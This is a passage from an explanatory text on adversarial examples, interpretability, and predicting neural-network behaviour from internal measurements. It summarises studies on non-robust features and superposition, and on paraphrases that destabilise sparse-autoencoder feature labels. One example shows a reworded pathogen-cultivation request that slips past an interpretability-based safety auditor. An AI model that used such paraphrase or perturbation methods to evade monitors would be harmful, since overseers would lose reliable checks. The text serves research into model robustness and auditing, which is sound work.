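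Patching works best with two prompts that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and running the agent again. The agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases and were often on different pages, so swapping activations between them was no longer meaningful.

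## Adversarial images: broken features or unintended ones

Nobody set out to cause GPT-2's wrong names or the web agent's invented page elements, but people can search for inputs that make a network fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's answer. In the best-known case, an image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice.

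Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many errors on adversarial images occur because classifiers respond to patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the right label. If so, many of these errors do not show that something inside the network is broken, even though they look as if they do.

### How tiny changes add up

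An invented classifier shows why invisible changes can be enough. It sorts photographs of 10,000 pixels into dogs and cats. Each pixel *i* has a brightness *x_i* between 0 and 1, and the classifier calculates

score = Σ_i *w_i* *x_i*.

The classifier outputs "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Half of the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01, so a uniformly grey picture scores zero.

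Suppose that in photographs of dogs, the pixels with positive weights have an average brightness of 0.505 and the others an average of 0.495. In photographs of cats, the averages are reversed. Individual pixels vary around these averages independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A guess from a single pixel would be right only about 52% of the time. But over 10,000 pixels, the small differences add up to an average score of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of 0.1 in the score, so the classifier errs less than once in a million photographs.

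An attacker takes a typical photograph of a dog, darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. The photograph still looks like a dog but has the score of a typical cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and the gap between their effect and the attacker's grows with the number of pixels.

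| Number of pixels | Effect of coordinated changes on the score | Typical effect of random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

Real classifiers are more complicated than simple sums, but an attacker can still find coordinated pixel changes with much the same calculation that trains a network. The attacker works out how the error depends on each pixel instead of each weight, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a chosen wrong answer.

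### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let *y* be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) over ordinary images *x* is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the most damaging change *δ* that the rules allow:

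E[min_δ *y*·*f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make this average negative.

The scaled score in the dog and cat example has a usefulness of about 0.98. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.01, its usefulness falls to −0.98, so the feature is non-robust. If the limit is 0.004, its usefulness falls only to about 0.2, so the same feature is robust. Robustness therefore depends on which changes people allow, and they usually choose changes that a human viewer would ignore. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, regardless of which changes are allowed.

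### The relabelled training set

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image collections contain useful non-robust features. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

1. They trained a network on the pictures in the usual way.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target class and altered the picture slightly so that this network put it in the target class.
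3. They gave the altered picture the target class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version, they picked each target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog the target class "cat". They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

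| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random version, ears and tails had almost no connection with the labels, so the new network could learn only from the alterations. If these had been noise that disrupted the first network, the new one would have learned nothing from them about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the alterations contained features that also occur in ordinary pictures and predict their classes.

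The fixed-rule result is lower but in some ways more persuasive. Every picture with the label "cat" looked like a dog, so a network that learned from visible features would have labeled ordinary dogs as cats. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the new network must have learned something that outweighed what people see in the pictures.

Eric Wallace objected that the second network was just learning from the first, because the alterations contained information the first network had learned about the correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that this was a form of transfer between networks, but replied that only non-robust features could have carried it. Gabriel Goh found that a little information about visible features leaks into the random version. This leak is less of a concern for the fixed-rule version, because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

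The explanation also implies that if different networks learn the same non-robust features, an adversarial example made for one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a single network. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often a normally trained network of that architecture was fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

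### What later experiments confirm and qualify

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with a fixed rule. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version on five sets of medical images. Networks that learned only from the alterations scored well above chance on all five. For example, they scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

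Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn to resist small alterations and so rely mainly on robust features. They tested both types of network on the original kind of image and on images they had degraded with blur, noise, compression and similar effects.

| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
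| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features therefore seem to help on familiar images and hurt on unfamiliar ones, even when nobody is attacking the network. The chest X-rays were an exception, and Mouton and colleagues used only small images and artificial damage, so the results may differ for scans from another hospital.

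Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples might have other causes, and Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues called these "adversarial bugs" and tried to find out how common they are. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one but from different random starting weights. If an alteration changes the answers of all these networks, it probably uses a feature of the data. If it changes only the attacked network's answer, it probably exploits a flaw specific to that network's weights.

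They measured this by comparing the four networks' average output before and after the alteration, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the outputs differ as much as they do for two ordinary pictures from the two classes. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% with a limit of five levels and 0.2% with eight. So bugs are common among the weakest attacks, but stronger attacks mostly use predictive features.

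The two kinds of example also behave differently. Crawford and colleagues made small further changes to the altered pictures by flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring them. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but examples made to fool only one network went back to the right label 86% of the time. A new network trained on this second kind scored 11.3% with random classes, which is close to guessing. They acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and their test relies on the assumption that networks trained from different starting weights learn similar features.

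### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose that 500 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each by 0.04. Each adds only 0.002 to "cat", but together they add 1, as the small changes to pixels did.

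Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they showed only that more robust versions seem to have less superposition, which they had to estimate indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial attacks.

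This explanation is compatible with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates an interfering mixture of useful features, from which a new network can learn. But if the explanation is right, training favoured storing many features in little space, and the vulnerability is a side effect. Training need not have favoured any response to the attacker's pattern.

### Patterns that the network helps to create

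The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the debate had overlooked a third possibility between real patterns and random noise. Some non-robust features may be artefacts, which he describes as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from an interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. A naive listener will conclude that it has, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

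Buckner's closest comparison comes from signal processing. One can approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from one value to another, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot accurately predicts where the jump is but is misleading about the signal's height. It could help someone time a patient's heartbeats, but it could cause serious mistakes if used to set a pacemaker's voltage.

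Something similar could happen in a classifier, which also transforms its input through many layers. The relabelling experiment does not rule this out, because an artefact that reliably accompanies dogs would also help a new network recognise dogs. Buckner allows that some non-robust features may instead be real patterns that people cannot perceive, like plumage colours visible only to animals with a fourth type of colour receptor.

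He suggests varying the method to tell the two apart. If very different networks find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The transfer between five architectures is some evidence for real patterns, although image classifiers may have enough in common to produce the same artefacts. Researchers could also look for the settings that produce a given feature. They have done this for programs that generate images, tracing a checkerboard pattern to the way the program enlarges its internal grid. Changing that step reduced the pattern.

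Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this proposal in *Natural Jammers*. They compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 2,140 of them, only the adversarially trained classifier was right. When they removed the fine detail from these photographs, the ordinary classifier got 31.8% right. Some improvement is unsurprising, since it had misclassified all of them before, but the result suggests that fine detail had misled it in many cases.

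Zhang and colleagues next transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network repeated its original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. When they put the detail back into its original photograph, the network gave the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The detail's effect therefore depended on the rest of the picture.

Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group that only the adversarially trained network got right, but about as many others joined it. This fits Buckner's idea that some patterns depend on how the network processes an image, but it isn't strong evidence because a real pattern could also depend on how fine detail lines up with larger shapes.

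### Broken, misfiring or unwanted

If a fine pattern predicts "dog" in the training pictures, a component that responds to it reduces the network's error, and on a theory such as Garson's, training retained the component because of this response. So the component is performing its function, and the objection is that people wanted the network to use ears and tails. This holds even if the pattern is an artefact, because training rewards prediction whatever the pattern's origin. Buckner notes that if "artefact" means an undesirable pattern, the same feature may be an artefact for one purpose and not for another.

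When the network gives the wrong answer on an altered picture, neither Millikan's view nor Neander's implies that the component is damaged. Detecting the pattern lowered the error only because the pattern usually came with a dog. An attacker who adds the pattern to a picture of a cat removes that Normal condition. On Millikan's view, the component then misfires, like a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet. On Neander's view, the component successfully detects the pattern, and only the network's answer is wrong.

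Identifying the component involved is harder. Ilyas and colleagues define a network's learned features as the values in its second-to-last layer, and a single value there could combine a visible shape with an invisible pattern. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that the two are highly entangled. Training may therefore preserve a neuron partly because of features that people want and partly because of features they don't.

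Adversarial bugs are different because nothing suggests that these responses helped in training. A selected-effects theorist would not count them as anything's function, but a response can lack a function without being a malfunction. They do not fit Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction either, because each of Crawford and colleagues' networks presumably has its own blind spots, so none is less reliable than others of its type.

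Vulnerability to attack could still be a misfunction, an undesirable side effect that comparable software avoids. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, with attacks limited to changes of eight brightness levels, an ordinary network was right on 0.7% of attacked pictures and an adversarially trained one on 61.6%. But the adversarially trained network was less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 87.8% compared with 94.1%. If robustness always reduces ordinary accuracy, vulnerability is more like an unavoidable by-product of that accuracy than a misfunction.

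Nobody could predict any of these failures from the description "recognises dogs". Someone who knows that the training pictures contain predictive non-robust features can expect attacks to exist and to transfer between networks, without looking inside any of them. An attacker generally needs the weights of the network, or of a similar one, to work out which pixels to change.

### Labels that change when the wording does

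Researchers often attach readable labels to a network's internal features to understand what it is responding to. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows that these labels can also be unstable under small changes to the input. The paper studies language models, where an attacker changes words instead of pixels.

The labels usually belong to features of a second network that approximates part of the model. A sparse autoencoder approximates the model's internal values and a transcoder approximates the output of a block of neurons, each using a small number of active features. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. In Ladner and Althoff's example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen have labels about pathogens, and a safety auditor who reads them would block the request. After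 a slight paraphrase, the most active features have labels about workplace culture, and the auditor would allow the request.

For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If 15 features are in both, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. They made the paraphrases by replacing one content word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before a target word, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. The table gives average overlaps across layers for some of the models.

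| Model and imitating network | One word replaced | All content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means fewer than five of the 20 features stayed the same. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap was 0.27 after one replacement and 0.05 after a full rephrasing. But the results vary widely. After one replacement, Gemma's autoencoder kept between 17 and 18 of its 20 features on average.

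Ladner and Althoff point out that these figures are upper bounds on the worst case, since their search may have missed paraphrases that do more damage. They also warn that the model may respond differently to a paraphrase. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed after 21% of the one-word replacements, and in those cases a change in the active features may correctly reflect the model's different response.

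They therefore also measured how closely the imitating network matches the model on inputs near the original sentence. In one layer, training GPT-2's autoencoder to match the model on such inputs lowered the upper limit they could prove for its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature would stay active under every change they considered. They attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

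If GPT-2 processes both versions of a sentence in the same way and only the autoencoder's features change, the description has failed. If the model has also switched from one sense of "culture" to another, the new label may be accurate, in which case the auditor has learned that the model misread the request. Comparing overlaps only for paraphrases that leave the model's prediction unchanged would help separate these cases, though not completely, because a model can reach the same prediction in different ways.

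## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals

If a paraphrase can change the labels on a network's internal features, an auditor cannot rely on those labels to predict the network's behaviour. Other internal measurements may work better. Several research groups have tested this by using such measurements to predict how networks will behave on new inputs, then checking the predictions.

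### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets True or False. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* brackets of a string of length *n*. Two rules fit every training string:

- *Equal count* labels a string True if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
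- *Nested* also requires *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The two rules give different labels to the string ")(". It has one bracket of each kind, so the equal-count rule labels it True. But after the first bracket, *c* is 1 and *o* is 0, so the nested rule labels it False.

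| String | Kind found in training? | Equal count | Nested | Starts with "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | yes | True | True | True |
| "((()" | yes | False | False | True |
| "))()" | yes | False | False | False |
| ")(" | no | True | False | False |
| "())(" | no | True | False | True |

Every network was right on at least 99% of familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. On these, 66 networks always answered True, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 answered False at least 90% of the time. Another 18 used a different rule, answering True if the string began with an opening bracket.

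All 270 networks were trained on the same task with the same kind of data, so knowing what they were trained to do isn't enough to predict which ones will label ")(" True.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Each network gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how attention heads distribute their weight from that marker. In "())(", the number of opening brackets minus closing ones runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so only the third bracket breaks the nested rule. A head tracks violations on this string if it gives the third bracket either the most weight of the four brackets or the least. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it separates violations from other brackets in this way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds.

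They searched for such heads using only familiar strings, and predicted that a network with at least one would follow the nested rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings False. The method missed about a third of the networks that labelled the strings this way, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

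A useful prediction has to add something to what we already know about a network, such as its number of layers. Li and colleagues therefore compared several predictors on held-out networks. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nested rule ranks above a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Held-out networks with familiar training settings | Held-out networks with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
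|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When other networks with the same number of layers and weight decay are available, those settings alone predict behaviour best, so examining the internals is unnecessary. The attention heads become useful when the combination of settings is new. The scores for familiar settings are somewhat inflated for every method, because those tests included one-layer networks, which never learned the nested rule and never had hierarchical heads.

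The five general statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of weight near the end of the string. They do not refer to nesting, yet they predict slightly better than the heads that seem to track it. Their disadvantage is that Li and colleagues had to fit them to networks whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew, whereas looking for hierarchical heads does not require such networks.

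A similar result held for 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network should move "does" to the front, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences. Networks with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to choose "does" on new ones, with a ranking score of 0.76.

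### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a network attend equally to all earlier tokens. The result depended on the type of hierarchical head.

*Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to brackets that break the rule. As expected, networks with these heads followed the nested rule less after the ablation. *Sign-matching* heads give more weight to violations only if the string as a whole has too many closing brackets, and otherwise give more weight to the other brackets. Networks with these heads followed the nested rule more after the ablation. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the nested rule, even though the heads themselves made it follow the rule less. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller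 effects.

Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is linked to a different tolerance of painkillers. Dyeing the hair would not change the tolerance, but hair colour still helps predict it. Similarly, whatever leads a network to learn nesting may also produce sign-matching heads.

The evidence for this separation is limited, because it comes from heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads using familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce nested answers for both types. Anyone making a real prediction would have to use familiar strings, since a person who can run the network on the new ones can just read its answers. The question-forming networks are a cleaner example, because there Li and colleagues found the heads on familiar sentences, and ablating them changed the networks' preference for the right verb by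 less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues regard the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

The effects of ablations on familiar inputs can also be a poor guide to their effects on new ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

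Even the successful predictions are based on the function a network computes, such as "labels properly nested strings True", rather than the steps it takes, and different procedures can compute the same function. Li and colleagues infer the rule from attention patterns, and say that prediction is enough for their purpose even if the patterns are not part of the mechanism. Their experiments therefore support looking inside networks more than they support describing networks by their procedures.

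### Is a network that learned the wrong rule malfunctioning?

If the developers wanted the nested rule, a network that labels ")(" True makes an error by their standard, and on Tucker's account it miscomputes. But its weights are intact, and the equal-count rule gave exactly the same results in training as the nested rule. As with Kripke's quaddition, only the developers' intention makes one of the two functions correct.

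Under Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction, labelling ")(" True could be a sign of dysfunction in one network and not in another, depending on the choice of type. If the type is "one-layer networks trained on these strings", the label is normal, since none of them learned nesting. If the type is "two-layer networks trained on these strings", it is unusual. Only 2% of those networks leaned towards equal count, and these could count as dysfunctional.

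The 18 networks that judged new strings by the first bracket used a rule that is right on all the True training strings and half of the False ones, or 75% overall. Learning this rule would have reduced the error early in training, but the networks cannot have been labelling familiar strings this way by the end, when they got at least 99% of them right. Li and colleagues suggest that a leftover circuit still applies the old rule, and that the rest of the network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. In line with this, the rule survived only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts that no longer reduce the error.

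If that explanation is right, the leftover circuit does what it always did, and the components that should override it misfire. Those components worked during training only because every training string with equal counts was also properly nested. But nobody has located the leftover circuit or the components that should override it, so this remains a conjecture.

Li and colleagues also raise the possibility that sign-matching heads malfunction on new strings. Alternatively, they suggest, these heads could be side effects of learning the nested rule, in which case they may have no function to fail at. The small effect of ablation on familiar strings fits this view, although other heads may have compensated. Showing a malfunction would require finding something that the heads contributed during training and no longer contribute on new strings. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching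 on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones, so the description "sign-matching" does not hold for them on new strings, whether or not they malfunctioned.

### Predicting which answers are correct

Developers of a large language model rarely have hundreds of versions to compare, so they are more likely to want to know which of a single model's answers to trust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing the steps Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses to solve a task helps identify its errors.

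They began with a causal variable, a quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer. In one version of the name-completion task, this variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. They then searched for directions in activation space that encode the variable, checking that swapping the values along those directions between two prompts changed the answer as expected.

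The more successful of the two methods is *counterfactual simulation*. Suppose a new prompt mentions Mary and then John, then repeats John, and the model answers "Mary".

1. The researchers read off the variable's value from the run on this prompt. If the model solved the task in the usual way, the value should mean "first name".
2. They take a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, with the names Anna and Tom, in which Anna is repeated and the answer is "Tom".
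3. They insert the value from the new prompt into the run on this one. The answer should change to "Anna", the first name.
4. They repeat this with other known prompts. If the answer comes out as expected in 18 of 20 runs, the score is 0.9.

A low score suggests that the model reached "Mary" in some other way, so they predict that the answer is wrong.

*Value probing* takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish "first" from "second" along the same directions, using prompts the model answered correctly. If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, they predict an error. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

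Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the tokens in its answer, and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. They tested each method on familiar prompts and on prompts changed in a way that should not affect the answer. The table gives ranking scores as before, but here they measure how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

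| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Name the person not repeated. Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Name a city's country. Different example cities | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
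| Multiple-choice exam. Misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Refuse to discuss Harry Potter. Reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe is often as good as counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts but usually does much worse on changed ones. On changed prompts, counterfactual simulation had the best score in eight of the ten tests that Huang and colleagues ran, and value probing was less consistent. Many locations inside the model predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did on changed prompts, and most of those had a causal role.

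However, some values in early layers predicted errors poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes wrong later. The reverse was true in the question-forming networks, where a component could predict behaviour without causing it.

### What counterfactual simulation assumes

Counterfactual simulation uses the answer the model has already given, so it checks an answer instead of forecasting one. In the name task, a simple program could also check the answer by finding the name that occurs once, which makes the near-perfect score for Chinese names less impressive than it looks. The method is more valuable where no such program exists, as with exam questions on many subjects, but there it does little or no better than confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little is known about the steps that such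 questions share.

The method could also miss errors in which the model stores the wrong value and gives the answer that matches it. If the model stored "second name" by mistake and answered "John", inserting that value into other runs would reliably produce their second names, so the score would be high although the answer is wrong. GPT-2 made this kind of mistake about Courtney's bone, where the usual heads passed on the wrong information. Huang and colleagues allow researchers to work out the expected value from the prompt instead, which would expose the mistake, but anyone who can do that already knows the right answer.

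Counterfactual simulation also assumes that the model has only one way of solving the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) present evidence from four tasks and three models that different examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms. They also show that a standard search can merge these mechanisms into one circuit that still looks faithful. If a model reached a right answer through a second mechanism, counterfactual simulation would wrongly flag the answer as an error.

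Huang and colleagues cannot inspect Llama's training data, so they call a prompt "out of distribution" if it differs from the original prompts in a way that is irrelevant to how the task should be solved. Some of these differences, such as spelling mistakes, must have been common in the training text. Their results therefore concern prompts unlike those researchers used to work out the mechanism, not necessarily prompts unlike anything in training.

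### Shared circuits for arithmetic

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) took a less detailed approach, testing only whether a model uses the same units for two kinds of problem. They gave 13 language models 2,000 problems in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

To find the units involved, they paired each problem with one in which plus and minus were exchanged. Each neuron received the score

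(*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′)) · ∂*M*/∂*a*,

where *a*(*x*) is its activation on 44 + 22, *a*(*x*′) is its activation on 44 − 22, and *M* measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second. The score estimates how much *M* would change if one copied the neuron's activation from the first problem into the second. Because *M* uses the model's own answers, the method works even when they are wrong. De Varda and colleagues defined the numeric circuit as the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on digits.

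| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Variation in correctness attributed to circuit use | Variation attributed to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The first two columns of figures cover all 13 models, and the last two cover only Llama-3.1-8B. An overlap of 0.145 means that the English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.58. The correlation in Italian was 0.47, which could be due to chance because there were only 13 models.

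To predict individual answers, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the numeric circuit's neurons on each problem. The model was almost always wrong when the total was low. A high total made a correct answer more likely, but the model still often failed, so low use of the circuit predicts failure better than high use predicts success. An intervention also supported the link between circuit use and correct answers. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, copying the circuit's activations from the original problem into its plus-minus counterpart had more effect on problems that the model got right than on those it got wrong.

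The last column of the table is a warning against giving circuits too much credit. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ_t *p*(*t*) · log *p*(*t*).

The entropy *H* is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the model, with no search for circuits. In English, entropy and circuit use explained about equal shares of the variation in correctness, but in Spanish entropy explained almost four times as much as circuit use. Circuit use added some information beyond entropy in all three languages, and it did at least as well as probes trained on thousands of labelled examples.

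De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they identified units but not the algorithm those units carry out. A low total also does not show that the model used a different circuit, because the score depends on activations. The neurons in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* had the wrong values in failed runs, and neurons like these could score low while remaining part of the mechanism.

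The size of a circuit's units also affects how to interpret overlap between circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task but are not specific to it, while circuits made of neurons are specific to the task but vary from one example to the next. Two tasks can therefore share large components even if the model uses a different procedure for each, and two examples of one task can share few neurons even if the model solves them in the same way.

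### Prediction without any procedure

Entropy predicts errors without describing how they arise. Doctors used cholesterol in the same way, to predict heart disease before they understood the biology. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for similar markers in neural networks.

Chou and colleagues' markers describe the shape of a network's internal data. An image classifier turns each picture into a vector in its second-to-last layer, so pictures of dogs form a cloud of points. One marker, effective dimension, measures roughly how many directions the cloud spreads in, with extra weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. Another, effective utility, is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than it needed to. Chou and colleagues found that networks with low values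 on both tended to do worse when someone reused their features to recognise new classes of object. They suggest that these networks have specialised too narrowly in their training classes.

They then tested the markers on published image classifiers. Each of 20 architectures had an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. They used the markers to predict which set would do better on nine other image datasets. Where the markers gave a clear prediction, it was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Predictions based on ImageNet accuracy were correct only 37% of the time.

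However, this comparison favours the markers. They pointed to the older weights for every architecture but one, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. Nobody would have had a good reason to adopt that rule in advance, and the markers did correctly identify the exception, but their advantage over the rule is small. They also failed to predict how well networks recognise familiar objects in noisy or blurred pictures, which ordinary test accuracy predicted best.

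The predictors in these studies also differ in what they require.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Describes steps? | Requires a run on the new input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | which rule a network follows | no, only a sign of the rule | no |
| Counterfactual simulation | whether an answer is correct | partly, through a variable | yes, including the answer |
| Use of the numeric circuit | whether an answer is correct | no | yes, including the answer |
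| Entropy | whether an answer is correct | no | yes |
| Geometric markers | which set of weights transfers better | no | no |

None of these predictors uses a full list of steps. Counterfactual simulation comes closest, but it requires the answer first. The invented digit comparison sets a higher standard because its steps let us predict each wrong answer in advance.

### What a fair test would need

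These experiments compare internal measurements with one another or with confidence, but they do not compare a description of steps with a description of purpose. To compare these descriptions, researchers would have to write both after studying a network on familiar inputs, then work out what each implies for new inputs before running them.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly argue that an interpretation must be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict something new. They imagine a translation model whose training text mentions only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that leads the model to use the masculine form in Spanish could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and testing it on familiar sentences can't show which. A sentence about a female doctor can, because the two readings lead to different predictions for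 it. Comparing purposes with procedures likewise requires inputs for which they lead to different predictions.

The purpose proposed for the model must also be plausible, such as "continues patterns" for GPT-J rather than "gives true answers". The test is unfair if researchers can refine their description of the steps after each failed prediction but not their description of the purpose, or vice versa.

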